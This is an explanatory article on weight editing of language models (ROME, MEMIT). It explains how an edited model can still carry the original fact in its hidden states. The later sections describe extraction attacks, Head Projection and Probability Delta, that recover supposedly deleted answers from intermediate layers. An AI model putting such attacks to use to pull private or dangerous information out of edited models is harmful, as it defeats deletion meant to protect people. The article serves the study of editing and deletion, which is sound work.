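# Original knowledge remaining in a language model's hidden states after weight editing

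## What is a weight edit, and how can an answer be read inside a model?

A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a language model's weights that makes the model give a new answer to a factual question. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store the facts the model learns from its training text. Some of those facts are wrong or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. Researchers have therefore built editors, which are procedures that take a trained model and a fact to change and compute an update to the weights. Two of the best-known editors, ROME and MEMIT, change only one or a few weight matrices.

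On standard tests, edited models usually give the new answer, but several research groups have found signs of the original answer inside models that no longer give it. Understanding that evidence requires knowing how a model recalls a fact, what an editor changes, and how to look for an answer in the middle of a computation.

### Facts as triples

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To check whether a model holds the fact, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and sees which token (a word or piece of a word) the model rates most probable next. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) write an edit as a change from (s, r, o) to (s, r, o\*), where o is the original answer, Paris in this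 example, and o\* is the new one, Berlin.

Much of the research deliberately uses false targets like this one. A model has almost certainly never read that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, so if it gives that answer after the edit, the edit probably caused it. Triples also have a direction. A model stores "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" separately from "The famous iron tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower", so changing both takes two edits.

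### How a model recalls a fact

The models in question are autoregressive transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that served in much of the early work, this vector has 1,600 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer *l* adds two more vectors to it:

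h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

The term a^l comes from the layer's attention heads and m^l from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a pair of matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Attention heads move information from the vector at an earlier token into the vector at a later one, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and token position a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

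Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless another layer deletes it by writing its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. An edit that makes one layer push toward Berlin does not by itself stop other layers from pushing toward Paris.

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places in this stream that matter most for a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. The clean run records every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually fails to give the correct answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its clean value, to measure how much of the answer's probability returns.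 Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower", in the running example), recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then worked out an account of recall in three steps, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J:

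1. The early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject. For the Eiffel Tower these might include Paris, France, iron and tourism.
2. Information about the relation ("is located in the city of") reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the subject's vector, and write it at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

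They tested the account by switching off parts of the model. They first measured what share of the top 50 tokens for the subject's vector were related to the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP updates at the subject's last token lowered that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates.

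In the study, before attention extracted the eventual answer, it ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens promoted by the subject's vector, so a fact can be present at the subject's position without being prominent. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, the parameters of an attention head encoded the link between subject and answer. Attention heads can therefore store such links too, but ROME and MEMIT change only MLP layers.

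Later work has kept this general picture but added complications. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar picture as canonical, but cites evidence that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy among the layers that process the subject's tokens. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) also found differences between model families. They confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models.

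### What ROME and MEMIT change

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from the same paper as causal tracing. It changes only the second of the two matrices in one middle layer's MLP. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the end of a subject's name, and the value is the vector that the matrix then adds to the residual stream. An edit takes three steps.

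First, the editor finds the key for the Eiffel Tower by feeding the model the subject's name after several short random texts and averaging the vectors that arrive at the matrix. Next, it searches for a new value vector that would make the model continue the prompt with Berlin if the MLP produced it at "Tower". A penalty in this search discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", to preserve the model's representation of the subject as a tower. Finally, the editor adjusts the matrix so that the key produces the new value, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

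MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) use it to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. For each fact, MEMIT searches for a vector that produces the new answer when added to the layer 8 hidden state at the subject's last token. It then edits an MLP matrix in each layer in turn, from the lowest up, so that each layer supplies a roughly equal share of that vector. ROME makes its one key produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors on every fact, old and new, and keeps their total low. This lets it write thousands of facts in one batch.

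Both editors are locate-then-edit methods, which identify layers thought to hold a fact and compute an update to them. Later methods of this kind include PMET and AlphaEdit.

### How researchers score an edit

Most tests of these editors use one of two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, holds 21,919 records. Each pairs a true fact with a false replacement, and adds prompts that test how far the change reaches. Three scores come from it:

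- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the original on the edit prompt itself. Berlin has to beat Paris after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of".
- **Paraphrase generalisation** applies the same comparison to reworded prompts, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, one must travel to".
- **Locality**, also known as specificity or the neighbourhood score, checks similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. After "The Louvre is located in the city of", Paris still has to beat Berlin.

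The other dataset, zsRE, consists of question-answer pairs drawn from Wikipedia. Its efficacy score is stricter, since the new answer must be the most probable of all tokens. Its locality test is weaker because it uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact, while damage from an edit tends to affect closely related subjects.

The editing methods score well on these measures. The figures below are CounterFact scores for GPT-J, in percent, from the ROME and MEMIT papers. Before any edit, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in about 16% of cases.

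| Editor | Edits made to the model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME | 10,000, one after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

All three scores depend only on the final layer's output probabilities. Efficacy on CounterFact compares two of them, so an edited model would pass if it gave Berlin a probability of 0.30 and Paris 0.29. In practice, after single ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer led the original by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the edit prompt and 74.1 points on paraphrases, so the original had little probability left on those prompts. But even a wide margin at the final layer doesn't show what happened in the layers before it.

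Xie and colleagues edited a LLaMA-3 model with AlphaEdit and measured 100% efficacy. When they put an encyclopedia summary of the original answer before the same prompts, the model gave the original answer in 72.5% of cases. They had selected the test cases for this kind of reversion, so the figure is not a rate for edits in general. But it shows that the original answer can be recoverable despite a perfect efficacy score, which is some reason to look for it in the model's hidden states.

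### Reading an answer from a hidden state

The simplest tool for looking inside is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and treats it as though it were the final one:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer *l*, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix, and p_l gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain why this can work. The final hidden state equals h_l plus everything the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers.

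The following invented readout shows what a researcher might see at the last position of the Eiffel Tower prompt in an edited 48-layer model.

| After layer | Top token | P(Paris) | P(Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | the | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | the | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 24 | France | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 30 | Paris | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 36 | Paris | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 42 | Berlin | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 48 | Berlin | 0.02 | 0.95 |

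An efficacy test would use only the bottom row and count the edit as a success. However, the lens ranks Paris first at layers 30 and 36, so Paris is decodable there, meaning that a specified method can read it from the hidden state.

The table also shows that a small shift in logits can change which token is most likely. Under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Paris leads by about 0.2 logits at layer 36 and Berlin leads by about 3.9 at layer 48, so the last twelve layers shift the difference by about 4.1. They could do this by raising Berlin's logit, lowering Paris's, or both, and the probabilities alone are not enough to determine which.

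The plain lens reads middle layers as if they encoded tokens in the same way as the last layer, which is only roughly true. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a small correction for each layer, a matrix and an offset, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change in a middle hidden state would affect the final ones on average, and uses that estimate to translate the state into tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three.

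A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property. A linear probe computes softmax(W_probe · h + b), where training sets the matrix W_probe and the offset b from labelled examples. To look for original answers in an edited model, one could collect hidden states for many edited landmarks, label each with the city the model named before the edit, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then predicts the original city for the remaining landmarks, the hidden states still carry that information. Because a probe learns its own matrix instead of using the model's output matrix, as the lens does, it may find information that the lens misses. The researcher has to choose the property in advance, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A successful probe shows only that the information is present; the model may never use it.

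These tools can help investigate what happened to Paris when the edit made the model answer Berlin. The edit may have erased Paris, removing the information needed to recover it. Or it may have suppressed Paris, so that the model still retrieves it partway through its computation, but Berlin outweighs it before the output.

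## What does the weight update remove, and what does it leave in place?

ROME adds a correction to one weight matrix, so the original matrix remains as a term in the sum. The correction can cancel the original answer for some inputs, but the method doesn't require it to. The model's other weights don't change, and some of them may also encode the fact.

### Deriving the ROME update

ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP, W, which turns a key k into an output Wk. Meng and colleagues derive the update by treating W as a memory that training has already filled. The columns of a matrix K are the existing keys, and the columns of V are the values that belong to them. They assume that W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a matrix satisfies the normal equation:

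WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should keep the same error as small as possible while sending the subject's key k\* to the new value v\* exactly. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and the standard way to solve it is to introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and set to zero the derivative with respect to Ŵ of

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

The result is ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the normal equation eliminates V. With C written for KKᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore:

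Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Because V has dropped out, the editor needs only C and doesn't have to know what the matrix already stores. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors, which they collect by running Wikipedia articles through the model and sampling keys at all tokens, not just subject names.

Training does not literally solve a least-squares problem, but ROME's update formula doesn't require it to. The formula gives the update that puts v\* in place with the smallest total change to the matrix's outputs over the existing keys.

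### What happens to other keys

The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Its effect on any key k is

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit adds a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, to the output for every key. The multiplier for a key k is proportional to kᵀC⁻¹k\*, which measures how much k overlaps with k\* after discounting directions that are common among keys. At k\* the multiplier is 1, so the output changes by the full vector. For a key with no overlap it is 0, and the output doesn't change. It can also be negative, in which case the edit pushes the output the opposite way.

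In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, and the overlap is zero across a subspace of 6,399 dimensions. The matrix holds about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights, and ROME changes none of the others. (The low rank also leaves a recognisable pattern in the matrix, which some methods for reversing edits exploit.)

Benchmarks of general ability are consistent with such a narrow change. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, edited the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and tested it on eight benchmarks, including knowledge questions, reasoning and code. The unedited model averaged 32.7. After one edit, it averaged 32.5 with ROME and 32.8 with MEMIT. After 100 sequential edits, it averaged 18.3 with ROME and 3.1 with MEMIT. A long series of edits can therefore do a lot of general damage, but these scores are weak evidence of whether any particular original answer has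 gone.

The key also varies with context, because the vector that enters the matrix at "Tower" depends on the words before it. On a real prompt, this vector is close to k\* but not identical. Meng and colleagues therefore average k\* over random preceding texts. When they left those texts out, ROME's overall score on CounterFact, which combines efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and locality, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

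Some prompts never produce a key near k\*. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* describes an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. If the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model writes as if the tower were in Rome. When the subject and object are swapped and those words are missing, the model behaves as if unedited, and in the post's example it starts writing about the Colosseum. This fits the formula, since the correction depends on the subject's key. However, models store the two directions of a fact separately, so the example doesn't show that the original association with Paris remains where the edit did apply.

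### How the editor finds the new value

What happens at k\* depends on v\*, which ROME finds by the search described earlier, before it changes any weights. Meng and colleagues score each candidate vector z with a loss made of two terms:

L(z) = average of −log P(o\* | prompt) + KL divergence on "Eiffel Tower is a"

One term averages over copies of the same prompt with different random texts in front, and it falls as Berlin becomes more probable. The other term, a KL divergence, measures how far the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" have moved from those of the unedited model. Neither term measures whether Paris is still present in a hidden state.

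Minimizing the loss makes Paris less likely at the output, because probabilities sum to one and Berlin can't approach certainty unless Paris becomes improbable. The derivative of −log P(Berlin) with respect to Paris's logit is P(Paris). Early in the search, while Paris is still likely, gradient descent therefore lowers Paris's logit as well as raising Berlin's. As Berlin becomes more likely, P(Paris) approaches zero, and so does the pressure on Paris's logit. The search ends after 20 steps, or sooner if the loss drops to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for Berlin if the other terms are negligible. After that, no further optimization removes what remains of Paris.

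ROME's implementation builds v\* from the MLP's existing output at the subject. It searches for a vector δ to add to that output, starting with δ = 0, so that v\* is approximately Wk\* + δ. It also penalises the length of δ and caps it. Any part of the old output that need not change to meet the search's objective therefore carries over into v\*.

The new value should build on the old output because the model also uses that output to recall other facts about the subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the subject comes before the relation, so at "Tower" the model hasn't yet processed the words about location. It computes the same vector there as it would for a question about the tower's height or designer. A value that held only "Berlin" would damage those other facts. The KL term is meant to prevent this, but it works imperfectly. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL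 to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, one sample of the edited model's text described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

ROME also leaves the layers before the edited one unchanged. In GPT-2 XL it edits layer 18, so on the same prompt, the hidden states below that layer are identical in the edited and unedited models at every token. If Paris was decodable from one of these states before the edit, it still is afterwards. This is certain without any experiment, but it may not be very significant, since the model may not have assembled the answer before layer 18.

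### A worked example

A memory with two-entry keys and two-entry outputs shows what the formula permits. Let the first entry of the output be support for the old answer and the second be support for the new one, with the larger entry winning. Let C be the identity matrix, so that overlap is just the ordinary dot product, and let

W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and k\* = (1, 0)

Before the edit, k\* gives (1, 0) and the old answer wins. Suppose the search returns the added vector δ = (0, 3). The denominator in Λ is 1, so Λ = (0, 3), and the update puts this vector into the first column of the matrix:

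Ŵ = [[1, 1], [3, 0]]

At k\* the output is now (1, 3). The new answer has more support, but support for the old answer is still 1.

The key k′ = (0.2, 0.98) has almost the same length as k\* but points in a rather different direction. It might come from a prompt that refers to the subject in an unusual way. Its overlap with k\* is 0.2, so the edit adds only a fifth of the full vector to its output. The result is (1.18, 0.6), which favors the old answer.

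The search could instead have returned δ = (−1, 3), which subtracts the old answer while adding the new one. The edited matrix would then be [[0, 1], [3, 0]].

| Added vector | Output at k\* (old, new) | Output at k′ (old, new) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1.18, 0) |
| (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (1.18, 0.6) |
| (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.98, 0.6) |

Both edits would pass an efficacy test at k\*, although (0, 3) leaves the old answer in the matrix's output there, while (−1, 3) cancels it completely. Even (−1, 3) leaves the old answer ahead of the new one at k′, because k′ receives only a fifth of the cancellation.

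In a real model, information about Paris lies along directions rather than in an entry labelled "old answer", and nobody has fully mapped how later layers use those directions. δ may cancel some, all or none of this information. ROME's loss permits all three outcomes, so which one a given edit produces is an empirical question.

### MEMIT adds to the existing state

MEMIT makes the additive step explicit. For each fact, Meng and colleagues define a target hidden state at the last edited layer, L:

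z = h^L + δ

Here h^L is the unedited model's hidden state at the end of the subject's name. The search for δ rewards a high probability for the new answer and, as with ROME, includes no penalty for leaving the original answer in the state.

MEMIT also limits the length of δ, to three-quarters of the length of h^L in GPT-J. The target therefore keeps at least a quarter of the original state's length in its original direction, even if δ points in the opposite direction. But the information about one answer may take up only a small part of the state, and a δ within the limit could still cancel that part.

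MEMIT spreads δ over the edited layers. At each one, it measures how far the layer 8 state still is from the target and divides that distance by the number of layers left, including the current one. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* describes computing one target state and distributing it over earlier layers as common among parameter-editing methods.

Each layer's matrix changes by

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

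K₁ holds the keys of the edited facts and R the vectors that the layer should add for them, while C₀ plays the role of C and carries a weight for the old keys. For a single fact with key k₁ and vector r, the formula simplifies, and the change to any other key k is

Δk = r × (kᵀC₀⁻¹k₁) / (1 + k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁)

This matrix has the same form as ROME's, but the extra 1 in the denominator makes it add slightly less than r, even at k₁. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference by treating both editors as versions of one objective, where only ROME requires the new pairs to be memorised exactly. The objective also preserves the outputs for old keys, but it has no part for forgetting.

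The weight on the old keys sets the balance between preserving other facts and storing the new ones. When Meng and colleagues raised it in GPT-J, locality improved, but efficacy and paraphrase generalisation fell. A large batch also changes a matrix far more than a single edit does, because the rank of the change can grow with the number of facts. How much of an original answer remains could therefore differ between a single edit and a batch of 10,000.

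### The rest of the model can still supply the fact

Even a perfect cancellation inside the edited matrix would remove only that matrix's contribution. There is good evidence that a fact usually depends on more than one layer. The causal-tracing result for MLPs described earlier, a peak effect of 6.6 percentage points, came from restoring ten consecutive MLP layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored a single MLP output, the effect was generally negligible, and they concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers. Editing one MLP matrix leaves the weights of the others unchanged, along with those of the attention heads, which can also encode links between subjects and answers.

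The information may also sit at a different token from the one the editor targets. Meng and colleagues show several cases in which the last token of a name isn't decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the lookup that leads to Microsoft happens at "Windows". When the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, "Electric" hardly matters. An edit keyed to the end of such a name may barely change the state at the word that carries the fact, and later attention heads can still read from that word. These names are exceptions, but the original answer could plausibly survive in them.

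Later layers can also compensate when an earlier one fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. They replaced each layer's output at the last token, one layer at a time, with that layer's output from a different prompt, which removes its usual contribution. They then measured how much every later layer added to the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first.

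Removing a layer usually lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer had contributed, even though later layers might also have depended on it. After an attention layer was knocked out, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the leading token's logit down, pushed it down less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that normally added 2 logits to the answer would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

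In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small. They suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause, which they do not claim to know.

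The finding applies most directly to edits that cancel the old answer, like (−1, 3) in the worked example. If an edit removes Paris from one layer's output, later layers might restore some of it. An edit like (0, 3) removes nothing, so later layers have nothing to restore. The comparison is loose because McGrath and colleagues knocked out layers at the last token of the prompt in an unedited model, whereas ROME and MEMIT change what MLPs write at the end of the subject's name and add a strong signal for a competing answer. The experiment makes it plausible that later layers counteract an edit, but it doesn't measure how much.

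### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If locate-then-edit methods worked by finding a stored fact and changing it there, a successful edit would be some evidence that the editor had found where the fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested, one fact at a time, whether edit success is related to where the fact appears to be stored.

They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information about the answer the MLPs around each layer carried, measured as the fraction of the original probability that those layers could restore. They also ran ROME on the fact at nine layers, from the first to the last. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain.

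Tracing effects often peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit by default. For many facts, they peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at the default layer still succeeded, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6, and the average exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

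When nearly every edit at a layer succeeds, little variation remains for tracing or anything else to predict. Most of the variance that the choice of layer explains probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others. The high scores are still the important result. If tracing effects showed where an edit had to go, a fact whose effect peaked at layer 18 should have been hard to change at layer 6, and it generally wasn't.

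Hase and colleagues also tried to restore the connection between causal tracing results and edit success by changing the editing task. Some variants erased a fact or strengthened it. Another, called Fact Forcing, raised the probability of the correct answer when the subject was noisy, as in causal tracing. Tracing results and edit success were most closely related in Fact Forcing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

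Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why an editor can write a new answer in many places. It would also mean that an edit can work somewhere other than where training put the old answer.

A successful ROME edit shows that one matrix can produce a signal strong enough to change the output. The edit leaves the weights in other layers unchanged, so if those layers held the original fact, they still do. "Overwriting" is therefore a misleading word for what these editors do, because overwriting a file replaces the old data with the new.

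The edited model may no longer compute the original answer, even if the weights outside the edited layer are unchanged. An edit at layer 6 changes the vector that every later layer receives at the subject's position. A later MLP that used to respond to the Eiffel Tower by writing "Paris" may now receive a different key and write something else. Causal tracing doesn't show whether the edited model still computes the original answer, because it measures which hidden states can restore an answer in the unedited model, and a state can carry information that another layer's weights supplied.

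## Can the old answer still be read from the hidden states?

The direct test is to edit a fact, run the edited model on the same prompt, and look for the original answer in the layers after the edit. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) were the first to do this systematically, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* They tested whether editing could delete private or dangerous information from a model whose weights anyone can download. They used ordinary facts as a stand-in for this information, so their results are also relevant to factual editing.

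### Turning hidden states into guesses

The test is an attack. An attacker with the edited model and a question uses the model to list candidate answers, and the attack succeeds if the original answer is on the list. The attack's budget, B, is the length of the list, and the success rate is the share of edited facts for which the attack succeeds.

Patil and colleagues give several reasons for allowing multiple guesses. Someone breaking into an account may get more than one try at the password, and a harasser could write to every address on a list. A person who had asked a company to delete their address would have grounds to complain if a known procedure returned it among ten candidates.

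A budget of 20 makes it harder to tell what an edited model retains. An attempt counts as a success if the original answer is among the 20 tokens, even if nothing distinguishes it from the other 19. GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 20 random guesses would almost never include the answer, although guesses at common answers, such as large cities, would include it more often.

Two of the attacks apply the logit lens to the edited model. The Head Projection attack takes the k most probable tokens at each layer in a chosen set L and pools them:

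C = ⋃ top-k(p_l), for all layers l in L

The budget is k times the number of layers. In the invented Eiffel Tower readout from earlier, the top tokens after layers 24, 30, 36 and 42 were France, Paris, Paris and Berlin. An attack with k = 1 on those four layers would therefore succeed, even though the model answers Berlin.

The Probability Delta attack measures how much each token's probability changes from one layer to the next, p_(l+1) − p_l, and collects the tokens with the largest rises, the largest falls, or both. The reasoning is that if a model retrieves an answer and then suppresses it, the answer's probability must rise and later fall. A token's probability can rise quickly without the token ever being among the few most probable, so this attack may find answers that Head Projection misses.

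In the remaining attack, Input Rephrasing, a separate model rewords the question, and the attacker samples several answers to each version. This attack needs no access to hidden states.

Patil and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited one fact at a time. They kept only facts that the model already knew and that had single-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. ROME edited layer 6 and MEMIT edited layers 5 to 7.

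The attacks were tuned on a separate set of 100 facts by varying the layers and the number of tokens taken from each layer (k), with at most 20 candidate tokens in total. The best Head Projection attack took the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. The best Probability Delta attack took the two tokens whose probability rose fastest in each of ten layers, 8 to 9 and 16 to 23. All of these layers come after the edited ones, so the edit can affect their hidden states.

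The tuning used separate facts, so it didn't fit the attacks to the test facts. But it did select the layers where the original answer was easiest to find, so attacks on randomly chosen layers would probably have lower success rates.

### How often the attacks worked

ROME and MEMIT each search for a vector that makes the model produce some target. Patil and colleagues kept the editors' update rules but varied the objective of this search. Three of their objectives change only what the model does at the output:

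- **Empty Response** trains the edit to make the model output a meaningless word, "dummy".
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the original answer, without specifying a replacement.
- **Error Injection** raises the probability of a false answer, as an ordinary CounterFact edit does.

The table gives success rates for a budget of 20, in percent. The first number in each cell is for Head Projection and the second is for Probability Delta.

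| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.8 / 37.7 | 36.8 / 59.1 | 67.1 / 72.6 | 88.6 / 88.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 / 25.4 | 41.4 / 43.8 | 39.2 / 46.2 | 42.5 / 42.1 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 / 99.8 | 20.7 / 45.1 | 98.6 / 98.8 | 89.7 / 80.6 |

After ROME edited the model to output "dummy" on CounterFact prompts, the attacks recovered the original answer for 37 to 38% of facts. The Probability Delta attack succeeded 18% of the time with a single guess, and allowing more than 20 guesses helped little. By the usual standard the edits had worked, since their average rewrite score was above 99%. So for a substantial minority of facts, the original answer was still prominent in a middle layer even though it was absent from the output.

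Even Fact Erasure, which explicitly penalises the original answer, left it readable from the hidden states for 22 to 46% of facts. Its loss measures the answer's probability only at the network's output, so an edit can lower this loss by making later layers cancel an answer that earlier layers still promote.

The original answer was usually easier to recover after MEMIT than after ROME. One possible reason is that MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, but Patil and colleagues caution that the two editors may have applied edits of different strength. Their results somewhat support this second explanation, since MEMIT had the lower rewrite score in 10 of the 12 comparisons and generally did less damage to the model's other knowledge. A stronger MEMIT edit might have left less of the original answer behind, so the experiment doesn't show that multi-layer editing is inherently worse at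 removing it.

The choice of replacement text also greatly affected how often the old answer remained readable after a ROME edit. With the same facts, model and editor, the Head Projection rate on CounterFact was 36.8% when the replacement was "dummy" and 54.9% when it was "I don't know".

### When the edit inserts a false answer

Patil and colleagues included Error Injection mainly for comparison, since teaching a model falsehoods is not a sensible way to protect a secret. But it is the closest of their objectives to what ROME and MEMIT normally do. It also had the highest recovery rates on CounterFact, where both attacks recovered the original answer for about 99% of facts with either editor.

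The paper has no separate row for an unedited model, but one failed edit can serve as an approximate baseline. Patil and colleagues also tried constrained fine-tuning, which adjusts a single MLP matrix by gradient descent and limits how far each weight can move. For one objective, this had no measurable effect on GPT-J's probability for the original answer or its accuracy on other facts. On this practically unedited model, the Head Projection attack succeeded for 99.3% of CounterFact facts and the Probability Delta attack for 96.9%. Both attacks worked about as well after ROME had inserted a false answer.

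Replacing an answer on CounterFact rarely pushed the original out of the top few tokens at every layer the attack used. The edit may still have weakened the original answer in the middle layers, since Head Projection can't detect moderate losses. If Paris fell from first place to fourth at layer 19, for example, the attack would still count as a success.

It is less clear why editing in a false answer should leave so much more of the original answer behind than editing in "dummy". One plausible explanation is that the false answers in CounterFact are of the same type as the true ones. An edit toward Berlin may strengthen features shared by many cities, including Paris, whereas an edit toward "dummy" would not. A later study, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), found a pattern consistent with this. After MEMIT edits, the edited MLP layers contributed more to both the original and new answers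 than they had to the original answer before the edit. However, the study didn't test whether similarity between the answers was the cause.

The results on zsRE are harder to explain. Head Projection recovered the original answer for 89.7% of facts after MEMIT edits but only 20.7% after ROME edits. Several simple explanations don't fit:

- The lens may work badly on zsRE, whose prompts are questions instead of sentences to complete. But in that case, the rate for MEMIT shouldn't be close to 90%. With Fact Erasure, ROME also left more answers readable on zsRE than on CounterFact.
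- ROME's edits may have been stronger. On zsRE they had a rewrite score of 99.4, compared with 85.9 for MEMIT. But ROME's score on CounterFact was almost the same, 99.3, and there the original answer remained readable for 99% of facts.
- The false answers may be of a different kind in zsRE. This could explain a difference between the datasets, but not why it appeared with only one of the editors.

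Some combination of these could still be responsible. The way the attack counts successes may also exaggerate the gap. Head Projection depends on rank, so the original answer drops off the list as soon as four other tokens overtake it at each of the five layers, even if its own logit hasn't changed. An edit that promoted a few new tokens could therefore lower the success rate without removing any of the original knowledge.

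The Probability Delta results suggest that Head Projection missed some answers that were present. The Probability Delta attack succeeded for 45.1% of zsRE facts after ROME edits, so for at least 24% of facts it found the original answer when Head Projection did not. The failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that the answer is gone.

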